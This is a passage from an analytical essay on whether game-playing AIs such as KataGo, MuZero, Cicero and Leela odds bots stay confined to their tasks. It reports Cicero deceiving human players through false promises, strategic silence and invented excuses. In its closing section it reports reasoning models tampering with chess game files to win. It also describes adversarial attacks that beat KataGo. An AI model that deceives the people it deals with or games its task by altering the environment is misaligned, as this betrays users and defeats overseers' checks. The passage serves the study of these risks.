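The weakness also appears in other programs modelled on DeepMind's. The same adversary, with no further training, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. One member of the research team, a strong Go player, learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would lead a professional to expect to beat anyone. AlphaZero itself was never available for such tests, but Timbers and colleagues attacked a private replica. They won 90 per cent of games when it played without search and 65 per cent when it searched with 800 visits.

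### More search, and defences

More search helped KataGo only modestly against the cyclic adversary. It still lost 82 per cent of games with a million visits per move and 72 per cent with 10 million, though these figures are rough because each comes from only 50 games. At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

One likely reason is that the search relies on the same network that makes the error. The value function repeatedly rates the ring as safe, so the average values stay high and the search is unlikely to explore the moves that would save the ring. The search accounts for the loss only when it follows a line far enough to reach the capture, and in some games that is too late for any move to help.

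KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some of its self-play games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended network, and the retrained version won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring of stones.

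In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again after KataGo had trained on such positions for longer, and also tested two new ones. The first put one KataGo network through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a winning attack and the network then trained against it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that working from small neighbourhoods might make large rings hard to judge.

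Each row below shows results for a cyclic adversary trained or retrained for that network. All the adversaries searched with 600 visits.

| Network under attack | Defence | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | none | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of cyclic positions | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
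| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year of cyclic positions | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years of cyclic positions | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Retrained KataGo, January 2024 | nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer, January 2024 | different architecture | – | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The rising figures for KataGo from 2023 to 2024 do not mean that the defence made it weaker, since the adversaries differed in how they trained and for how long. Every defence reliably stopped the attacks it had trained on but lost to a new adversary. The new attacks mostly varied the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. A human barely notices such differences, but KataGo's defences carried over poorly from one shape to another. A defence has to cover many shapes, because a ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected,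 and alive or nearly dead.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. In it, KataGo's December 2023 network gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This "gift" adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more. Another adversary won 81 per cent of games against the network from the nine-round defence at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. More search therefore corrects some of the value function's errors almost completely and others hardly at all, and nobody could have known in advance which errors it would correct.

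The nine-round defence was limited mainly by the computation needed to find attacks, which was 18 times that needed to train against them. Methods that find weaknesses with less computation might ease this limit. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one, MADRID, that doesn't require training an adversary, but it would have to find a wide variety of Go positions to be useful here.

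The vision transformer's defeat suggests that the convolutional design was not the cause. That leaves self-play as a leading candidate, because a program that plays only copies of itself will rarely reach positions that neither copy would allow. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) reviews attempts to widen the range of positions, including Go-Exploit, which starts some games from positions saved from earlier games and searches. Go-Exploit learned faster than AlphaZero and played better in Connect Four and on a small Go board. But variety alone may not be enough, because KataGo already started some of its games from altered positions before anyone found the cyclic attack.

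The gap between strong and correct play also appears in other games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that programs like AlphaZero can become champions without becoming experts. The argument concerns games where perfect play depends on a pattern that spans the whole board and that self-play seldom reveals.

The first transformer networks joined KataGo's public training run in August 2026, and its developers describe them as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier models. Nobody seems to have published an attack on them yet. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat was a good deal weaker, roughly at the level of top humans even with 32,768 visits, and they left open the possibility that a much deeper one would resist attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that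 combines convolutional and transformer layers, and Tseng and colleagues judged it more robust than a purely convolutional one but still vulnerable. It would be surprising if the new networks had no such weakness.

### Harmless without being accurate

In the argument from chess engines, a value function is harmless if using it to choose actions damages nothing outside the task. The record of AlphaZero and similar programs suggests that their value functions are harmless in this sense. Their strong play does not show that the value functions are also accurate, meaning that their estimates match the results that good play would bring. KataGo's value function was badly wrong about positions that an amateur can judge correctly. It lost games of Go as a result, but the errors did no damage outside the game.

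So accuracy did not keep KataGo safe, and it is not what confines Stockfish to chess. Omohundro's robot would be even more dangerous if its value function correctly estimated how much a stolen computer would help it win.

Wang and colleagues mention automated trading and self-driving cars, where an inaccurate value function could cause serious harm even if the system were not world-directed. A car that wrongly estimated a 99 per cent chance of a safe turn, as KataGo did of winning, could kill someone even if it had no interest in its own survival. Limiting search as a safety measure would mean keeping the search budget small, but a smaller budget made KataGo easier to beat.

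These failures would probably seldom arise by chance. KataGo still wins almost every game against ordinary players. The cyclic adversary needed more than 2,000 days of processor time and unlimited queries to KataGo's network, and few opponents have either. But once the attack was known, people could carry it out by hand. Before that, Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues could tell, nobody had exploited the weakness.

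## MuZero: searching with a model it learned itself

AlphaZero and KataGo learned to judge positions, but programmers supplied the rules that their searches followed. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, also learns a model to use in place of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero as a way to plan where no perfect simulator exists, as in most problems outside board games.

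David Silver, who worked on both AlphaZero and MuZero, described a system that can build "its own understanding of how the world works" in the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*. MuZero's world was a board or the screen of an Atari game. But while the rules of chess set the limits of Stockfish's model, nobody fixed the limits of MuZero's in advance, so its search might in principle reach beyond the game.

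### Three functions and one search

AlphaZero's search needs the rules for three jobs: working out the position after a move, listing the legal moves, and recognising that the game is over. MuZero does without them by using three functions, all parts of one neural network:

- The *representation* function $h$ turns recent observations into an array of numbers, the *hidden state*: $s_0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$. In Atari, the observations are the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions.
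- The *dynamics* function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: $r_k, s_k = g(s_{k-1}, a_k)$.
- The *prediction* function $f$ takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position: $\mathbf{p}_k, v_k = f(s_k)$.

Together, $h$ and $g$ are the program's world model.

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a bat to keep a ball in play and scores when the ball breaks a brick. One simulation, with invented numbers, could go like this:

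1. $h$ turns the recent screens into $s_0$, and $f$ gives staying still a probability of 0.5, moving right 0.3 and moving left 0.2.
2. The simulation picks an action by nearly the same selection rule as AlphaZero. It picks "right", which an earlier simulation has already tried, so it looks up the stored result: a reward of 0 and the hidden state $s_1$.
3. From $s_1$ it picks "stay", which is new. $g$ predicts a reward of 1, for a brick, and a hidden state $s_2$.
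4. $f$ estimates that play from $s_2$ will bring another 11 points.
5. The simulation adds up what "right" led to and updates the average for that action.

In Atari, MuZero multiplies rewards by $\gamma = 0.997$ for every step of delay, so the total in step 5 is

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 v_2 = 0 + 0.997 \times 1 + 0.997^2 \times 11 \approx 11.93.$$

After 50 simulations, the program picks an action, favouring those it tried most often in the simulations. It repeats that action for four frames and then searches again from the new screen. The search never generates a picture of a future screen.

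### What the model has to predict

To train MuZero, DeepMind took stretches of recorded play, applied $h$ at the start of each, and fed $g$ the next five actions that the program had really taken. Training then adjusted all three functions together to reduce the loss

$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left[ l^r(u_{t+k}, r_k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v_k) + l^p(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}_k) \right] + c \lVert \theta \rVert^2.$$

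The first term compares the predicted reward with the actual reward $u$. The second compares the predicted value with a target $z$. In board games $z$ is the final result, and in Atari it is the sum of the rewards over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. The third compares the policy with the visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ from the search, as in AlphaZero.

No term in MuZero's training loss compares a hidden state with a real screen or board, so the model can ignore a flashing background that never affects the score. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2020) gives the example that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops.

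### Results

The board-game results below come from matches in which MuZero and AlphaZero each had 800 simulations per move.

| Game | MuZero's simulations per move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 800 | slightly stronger than AlphaZero |
| Chess | 800 | about as strong as AlphaZero |
| Shogi | 800 | about as strong as AlphaZero |
| 57 Atari games | 50 | median score 2,041% of human testers' |

The previous best Atari program, R2D2, had a median score of 1,921 per cent without looking ahead. MuZero outscored it in 42 of the 57 games.

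Extra search helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero gained more than 1,000 Elo points when its search time rose from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move. It had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, yet it matched a search using the real rules when both had 10 seconds per move. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the program played well even with one, which amounts to following the policy without lookahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. If so, a small search budget would have done little to limit the trained program in most Atari games.

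### How good the learned model is

A model is called *value-equivalent* if it predicts the right total reward for every sequence of actions, even if its hidden states look nothing like the real game. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how close MuZero comes to this in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 copies on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 copies on Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted with the real rewards.

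When a copy followed its usual behaviour, its short-range predictions were almost exact, but its errors grew as it looked further ahead. The furthest it looked was ten steps, or five in Breakout. The researchers also tested every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in the pole task. The model's reward predictions were worse for sequences the program was less likely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models saved early in training were also bad at evaluating the better play that the same copy learned later.

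That is a problem for search, which is supposed to find better actions than the program would already choose. In a final test, He and colleagues removed the policy's guidance, giving all actions equal prior probability in the search, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. This unguided search failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. It partly worked in the pole task, but much worse than the same search using the task's true dynamics. With the policy's guidance restored, searching beat the policy alone in both control tasks but not in Breakout. The policy apparently also keeps MuZero's search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

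MuZero would probably be bad at predicting the results of an elaborate plan involving something outside the game, because it would have little relevant training data. This gives some protection, but not much, and the protection would weaken if MuZero had more of that data. The model could also overestimate a strange plan's value rather than underestimate it, and the search would then tend to favor that plan.

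Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, looked at the hidden states more directly by training MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In small-board Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the pictures mostly showed the right stones, even many moves ahead. Atari pictures were blurrier and became unreliable beyond the five steps that training covers. In Breakout the decoder failed to draw the ball. Since the score depends on the ball, this probably reflects the decoder's trouble with small objects more than a failure of the model to track the ball.

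Training with a decoder rewards the model for keeping visual detail, so an ordinary MuZero may retain less than these pictures show. The detail doesn't seem necessary for good play, because the decoder made little overall difference to how well the program played. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports the same result from a similar experiment, although there too the model became more faithful to the real environment. According to *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), the hidden states that $g$ predicts can even lie in a completely different region from those that $h$ produces from the real observations, because nothing in the loss makes the two agree.

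When the model is inaccurate, a larger search budget may also make play worse. Guei and colleagues found that more simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, which the program had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors accumulate over long imagined sequences.

### Can the search reach outside the game?

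MuZero's search breaks the rules of its games. The program checks legality only for the move it is about to play. Deeper in the tree, it relies on having learned that illegal moves don't happen. When Guei and colleagues decoded a Gomoku search tree, some branches put a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after Black had won, until White also completed a row of five. These errors mostly didn't affect the value estimates, which stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, so the program could still treat Black as the winner.

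These imagined moves had no effect because the program still had to play a legal one. But they complicate the Utrecht project's argument that a chess program cannot plan outside the search space its designers gave it, because MuZero's designers gave it hidden states that can represent whatever training makes useful. Only the list of moves it can output reliably confines the program.

The rewards determine whether MuZero's hidden states represent anything outside the game. Suppose an operator watches MuZero play Breakout and ends the session whenever the bat stays still for about a second. An ended session earns no more points, so the value targets would be low after the bat had been still, and training would favour a model that predicts this. The search would then keep the bat moving because the operator ends idle sessions. If the operator only watched, representing the operator would not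 reduce the loss.

This would be world-directed play, but in a very mild form. The model would need to learn only that being idle loses points, which requires no concept of a person. The search could not consider bribing or deceiving the operator, since its only actions are the positions of a joystick and a button. The test results from He and colleagues also suggest that the model would be poor at predicting how the operator reacts to anything MuZero had seldom tried.

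AlphaZero would be less exposed to the same influence, because the rules generate every position in its search tree regardless of what affects the training labels. MuZero's learned model can predict a sequence of events that includes the interruption itself. In DeepMind's experiments there was nothing of this kind to learn, because the rules of the board games and the Atari software determined every reward.

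### Compressing videos for YouTube

Unlike the other programs, MuZero has been used for more than playing games. In February 2022, DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* announced that a version of MuZero was helping to compress videos on part of YouTube's live traffic.

For each frame, the program chooses a whole number from 0 to 255, the *quantisation parameter*, which sets how heavily the software compresses it. A low number gives a better picture but uses more bits. The user sets a target for the video's average bitrate, so bits used on a still scene at the start are not available for a football match at the end. The program's inputs are statistics from a first pass over the video, the quality and size of the frames already compressed, the type of the next frame, and the target bitrate.

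Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, turned this into something like a game by having the program compete with its own past results. For each combination of video and target, they kept running averages of the picture quality, $\bar{P}$, and of the amount by which the result exceeded the target, $\bar{O}$. With $P$ and $O$ for the latest attempt, the reward is

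$$R = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sgn}(P - \bar{P}) & \text{if } O \le 0 \text{ and } \bar{O} \le 0, \\ \operatorname{sgn}\big(\max(\bar{O}, 0) - \max(O, 0)\big) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}$ is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The program first has to learn to stay within the target, and after that it wins by improving the picture. As it gets better the averages rise, so it always has a slightly stronger opponent.

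The researchers trained MuZero on 20,000 short videos, with 200 simulations per decision, and tested it on 3,062 five-second clips. The better of two versions needed an average of 6.28 per cent fewer bits than the standard controller to reach the same quality on a pixel-based measure. On VMAF, which is meant to track perceived quality, the saving was 1.88 per cent. MuZero went over the target on 16 per cent of videos, against 64 per cent for the standard controller. In one clip with a scene change near the end, the standard controller ran out of bits, while MuZero had saved some from the first 140 frames. On the live traffic, DeepMind reported an average saving of 4 per cent.

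The 6.28 per cent came from a program that did no search. Because a compressor has to work quickly, Mandhane and colleagues used tree search only in training and then took the number to which the policy gave the highest probability. A limit on search therefore could not have been what kept the program harmless in the tests. DeepMind didn't say in its announcement whether the live version searches.

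MuZero's action set did not widen when it moved from games to a real product, because the compression software accepted only one number per frame. It replaced an ordinary controller and produced the same kind of output. It could make a video blurrier or larger, which affects real viewers, but it could not recommend a video, edit a title or send a message. Its reward came entirely from the compression software's measurements of quality and size, so viewers had no influence on whether MuZero won.

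If YouTube had rewarded MuZero for how long people watched, training would have favoured a model that predicted viewers' reactions. The program would have learned to use its choice among 256 levels of compression to keep people watching, although that choice offers little power over anyone.

Engineers can give MuZero more actions to choose from without changing the algorithm. Zhernov told Fortune (2022) that DeepMind wanted to see whether MuZero could do better with more compression settings to adjust. The Decoder reports that the US Air Force used ARTUµ, an algorithm based on MuZero, to control sensors and tactical navigation systems in flight. A mistake there could do far more damage than one in video compression, whether or not the program represents anything beyond its task.

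The video work also shows that designers can influence what a learned model represents. The researchers trained the network to predict several measurements of the compression process as well as the policy and value, and they found these extra targets crucial for learning a model good enough to search with. Adding such targets can lead the model to represent facts that it might not have learned from the reward alone.

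### How broad its successors are

Most extensions of MuZero adapt it to new kinds of problems. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes Stochastic MuZero, for games with chance such as backgammon, and Sampled MuZero, for tasks with very many or continuous actions. MuZero Unplugged learns from recorded data, and EfficientZero adds a loss term that trains the predicted hidden states to match those computed from later observations. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses MuZero as its example of a world model built for planning.

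MuZero needed separate training for each game. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) introduced ScaleZero, which trains one network on many tasks at once. When they trained an earlier planner, UniZero, on eight Atari games together, it mastered Pong, but its performance in Seaquest improved for a while and then collapsed. Updates from the easy games were overwhelming those from the hard ones, and more and more of the network's units had stopped responding. ScaleZero avoids this by sending different inputs through different parts of the network.

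Pu and colleagues tested ScaleZero on 26 Atari games, 18 tasks of controlling simulated bodies, and four text adventures, which is a wide range for a planner of this type and even includes language. It performed about as well as programs trained on one task each. But all 48 tasks are closed domains, so representing the people running the computer still wouldn't help the network perform them.

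## Cicero: a search that includes other people

A program that cannot predict people plays the board game Diplomacy badly. Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. A player wins by holding more than half of them. Each turn begins with negotiation, when any two players can exchange private messages about anything. Then all seven submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need allies, but no rule makes anyone keep a promise. If the game ends without a winner, the number of centres each player holds determines their score.

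In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays the full game of Diplomacy, including the messages between players. Its designers could not simply copy AlphaZero. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that a program that trains only against itself can settle on habits that no human ally would understand or accept. They had seen this happen in Diplomacy without messages, where a self-play program that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly in games with several humans.

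### Predicting the other players

Cicero's search looks one turn ahead. It predicts the other players' orders, looks for the best response, and uses a learned value function to score the resulting position.

The predictions start from an *anchor policy*, a network trained to imitate human players, which takes into account both the board and the conversation so far. Imitation alone is unreliable, because the network can pick up accidental links between what people write and what they do. Cicero therefore assumes that each player $i$ partly plays like a typical human and partly looks after their own interests. In a method called piKL, the player's policy $\pi_i$ maximises

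$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the value the player can expect if everyone else follows the policies $\pi_{-i}$, $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the player's policy departs from the anchor. The number $\lambda$ sets how much such a departure costs. If the other players' policies are fixed, the solution gives each possible set of orders $a$ a probability proportional to

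$$\tau_i(a)\, e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda},$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is the value of those orders to the player.

Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet, and the anchor policy gives an 80 per cent chance that England will do so and a 20 per cent chance that it will attack. Withdrawing is worth 0.50 to England and attacking 0.60. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two weights are about 118.7 and 80.7, so the predicted chance of an attack rises to about 40 per cent. With $\lambda = 1$ it would be 22 per cent, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ an attack would be almost certain. Cicero therefore predicts that a promise is less likely to be kept when breaking it would benefit the player who made it, but it has no separate test for whether a message is a lie.

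Each player's best orders depend on everybody else's, so Cicero repeats the calculation many times and averages the results. It then samples 1,000 combinations of orders for the other players, weights them to allow for private deals it cannot see, and chooses its own orders by

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; u(a, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003.$$

The second term favours what a human would probably do after the same conversation, which includes keeping promises, but it is weak. Suppose a promise makes a betrayal a hundred times less likely than the promised move under the anchor policy. The search will still rank the betrayal higher if its value to Cicero is more than about 0.014 above that of the promised move.

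Cicero learned its value function from self-play, with piKL keeping its play close to how humans play. Those games contained no conversations, because simulating conversations would have required far too much computation.

### Turning plans into messages

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes Cicero's messages. Meta first trained it on text from the internet, then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games on the website webDiplomacy. Along with the board and the conversation, the model receives an *intent*, a list of moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. For the current turn, the intent contains the moves Cicero plans to play and, from the moves the recipient is reasonably likely to make, the ones that would help Cicero most. If the intent has Cicero entering Bulgaria with Austria's support, the model might write a message to Austria requesting that support.

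To teach the model this link, the researchers had to label millions of old messages with the moves they referred to. They couldn't use the moves people went on to make, since some messages were lies. They trained a labelling network on exchanges that seemed truthful, so that it would label each message with the moves an honest writer would have intended.

Several filters then check each candidate message. One group of 16 classifiers looks for nonsense and caught 83 per cent of it in a small test. Another filter removes messages that contradict the intent and caught 65 per cent of them.

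Another filter removes messages that would weaken Cicero's position. For each candidate, Cicero predicts how everyone would play after the message was sent, and drops the message if it lowers the expected value of Cicero's planned orders. Telling Germany about a planned attack on Germany would fail this check, because Germany would then defend itself.

### The trial

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league on webDiplomacy between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won a tournament with 21 participants.

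The website told users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told Cicero's opponents in those games that they were playing a program. One player said in a chat after a game that they suspected it. Meta revealed Cicero's identity after the research ended.

### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Honesty was partly a strategy. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* explains that strong players lie less than beginners because reliable alliances let them make longer plans, and Meta advertised "honesty as a tactic". Outside Meta, The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* also called the program "almost entirely honest" and offered this as a clue to beating it.

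Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went through the game transcripts and disagreed. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend the area if anyone invaded, and once England believed the promise, told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues point out that a change of plan cannot explain this, since Cicero made the plan with Germany before its promise to England. In the same game it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. It finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another game, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

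*AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require deciding whether Cicero has beliefs or intentions. The survey also quotes Mike Lewis, a member of Meta's team, as claiming that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. A forum post, *We need to talk about Cicero*, criticises Meta's paper for mentioning no misbehaviour. That is a little unfair, since Bakhtin and colleagues did acknowledge in the paper that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans.

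Cicero's design explains much of what Park and colleagues found. Each message was supposed to match the orders Cicero was planning at the time, but Cicero recalculated its plan after every message and played the final version. Promises about later turns were even less closely tied to its plans, because the later moves in an intent came from a network that imitates humans, not from the planner. An intent also contains moves for only two players, so it cannot represent a promise to defend England if somebody else attacks. Small talk, such as a message about a girlfriend, was not tied to any facts.

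The search therefore probably never compared a fake alliance with a real one and chose the fake. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model its effect on relationships over a whole game. "Largely honest" fairly describes what Cicero wrote about its next move. But Lewis's claim was wrong in any ordinary sense, because the planner attacked allies whenever that scored well enough, and the promise misled England whichever part of the program produced it.

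Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, has since described a subtler habit in an account collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026). He says Cicero generally did not lie about its plans but stopped writing to a player it was about to betray. Every honest message would have given the attack away, so the strategic filter rejected them all. On the next turn Cicero quite often apologised with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra presumes it picked up the excuse from human players, who often write this after a silence. Victims frequently forgave the move and kept cooperating, at least if Cicero hadn't already used the excuse on them.

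No step of Cicero's training rewarded a successful lie, since the self-play games had no messages and the language model only imitated people. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, another forum post, argues with low confidence that Cicero's deceptive abilities mostly come from reinforcement learning on a game where deception is useful. It seems to be wrong about the source, because Cicero learned to make excuses by imitating people, and the filter removed honest messages that would have hurt its position in the game.

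### Counting broken promises

Transcripts selected because they contain lies cannot show how common lying was. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 new games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. This time, the people knew that some of their opponents were programs. Cicero won 20 of the games.

The researchers asked the human players to enter their planned moves before each negotiation and to mark their own lies. They also trained a parser to extract promised and suggested moves from messages. They counted a broken commitment when a player promised a move and then didn't make it, and successful persuasion when a player switched from their original plan to a move somebody had suggested.

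| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By these measures, Cicero was less deceptive than the people it played and only about half as persuasive. Yet the players suspected it of lying more often, in 14.4 per cent of its messages against 7.1 per cent of messages from other humans. Their suspicions are poor evidence, though, because they correctly spotted only five lies in the 2,276 messages between humans.

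The figures for broken commitments are also unreliable. In a check on about 4,800 messages, only about half of the messages the detector flagged were real broken commitments, and it missed 29 per cent of the real ones. It looks for specific moves and checks back only one message, so it cannot detect a false offer of alliance, a strategic silence or an invented girlfriend. The study is good evidence that Cicero broke explicit promises less often than humans did, but it can't show how often Cicero misled people in the ways that Park and Zijlstra describe.

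Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether sending messages helps Cicero play. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player an estimated 0.2 supply centres, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Copies of Cicero are harder to persuade than people, so messages may help more against humans. But Jonathan May, who co-wrote the study, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero's real strength is choosing moves, and that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

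### Chess programs that play for human mistakes

Some chess programs also take their human opponents into account, but don't communicate with them. Volunteers have adapted the engine Leela Chess Zero to play *odds* games, in which it starts without one or more of its pieces. These positions are lost against perfect play, so the bots depend on their opponents' mistakes. According to the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, playing the best move matters much less in such games than keeping up the tension, and the bot may have to give away extra pawns to do so. A poster in the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) describes the bot as choosing the "trickiest" move over the strongest and avoiding trades of pieces, which would simplify the game.

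The bots use a specially trained network and a modified tree search. *Search-contempt* (2025), which introduced the search, describes it as an asymmetric version of AlphaZero's and reports a significant gain in strength in odds games. The program is also built on the crude assumption that its opponent is good enough to score 50 per cent at the given handicap. As a result, it often lets weaker players draw early.

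Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the new network, playing without a knight, beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, two losses and two draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports another knight-odds match, in which Awonder Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six.

The bots have since done well with larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers 31 slow games in which the bot played without a rook against players rated from 1900 to 2463. The bot won 18, drew eight and lost five, although it moved at blitz speed and its opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. In its five losses, the human's accuracy was at least 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish. In blitz without a rook, its record against grandmasters from the world's top 50 was 39 wins, 11 draws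 and nine losses. In early 2026 the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela in blitz when it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, did so, by 20 points to 14.

Humans still do better against the bot when they have more time. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games a strong grandmaster, rated around 2600, would break even against the bot if it started without one knight.

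### When words are moves

A Leela odds bot exploits people's tendency to get tired, run short of time and overlook things in complicated positions. But it can affect a person only through its chess moves, so it cannot tell an opponent that the position is a draw or ask for a rematch.

When players need allies, however, they can communicate through their moves. Meta also built Diplodocus, a program for a version of Diplomacy that forbids messages. Zijlstra recalled a game in which Diplodocus entered his home territory, then repeatedly gave his units support that had no tactical use. He took this as an offer to cooperate, so he started working with it and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

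Cicero's actions include English sentences, and its world model includes what people will do after reading them, so influencing people is an ordinary part of playing well. Neither its learned value function nor the limit on its search, one turn and 1,000 sampled combinations, protected its opponents from coming away with false beliefs that helped it win.

Legal moves confine Stockfish to chess, but Cicero could also send free text, which can contain a bribe or a threat as easily as a request for support in Bulgaria. Cicero stayed close to the game for other reasons. Its language model imitated Diplomacy players, its intents contained only moves on the board, and it had filters for abusive and off-topic messages. The planner also supplied only a plan and never searched for the most persuasive sentence, and the strategic filter could only reject what the language model had written. General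 language models aren't restricted to Diplomacy in this way, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any of them play the full game.

Cicero's value function also estimated only results on the board, so a player's trust had value only if it led to better moves, and nothing after the final turn had any value. By the definition used for the chess engines, Cicero was not world-directed, although it did affect real people. For a version rewarded for its standing in the league over several years, what those people thought of it between games would have had value too. The humans who played in Wongkamjan's games seem to have understood the difference. Of the 318 messages they marked as their own lies, they had sent 273 to Cicero, apparently because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

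## Reasoning models told to beat a chess engine

*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, by Alexander Bondarenko, Denis Volk, Dmitrii Volkov and Jeffrey Ladish, describes an experiment in which language models were told to win at chess against Stockfish. It was published in early 2025 by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the offensive abilities of AI systems. Cicero could write anything to its opponents, but it had no access to the software that ran the game. The language models had that access, and some of them tampered with the game instead of playing it.

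*Specification gaming* means meeting the stated measure of success in a way its designers did not intend. The players were *language-model agents*, which run in a loop with tools that let their outputs act on software. Several were also *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they act. A reasoning model can consider several courses of action in these steps and reject some of them, but it has no separate value function or tree search like AlphaZero's.

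### The Palisade experiment

*Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that each model played Black and entered its moves through a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. A shell can also read and change files, so the models' action set contained much more than legal moves, including commands that could alter the files that stored the game.

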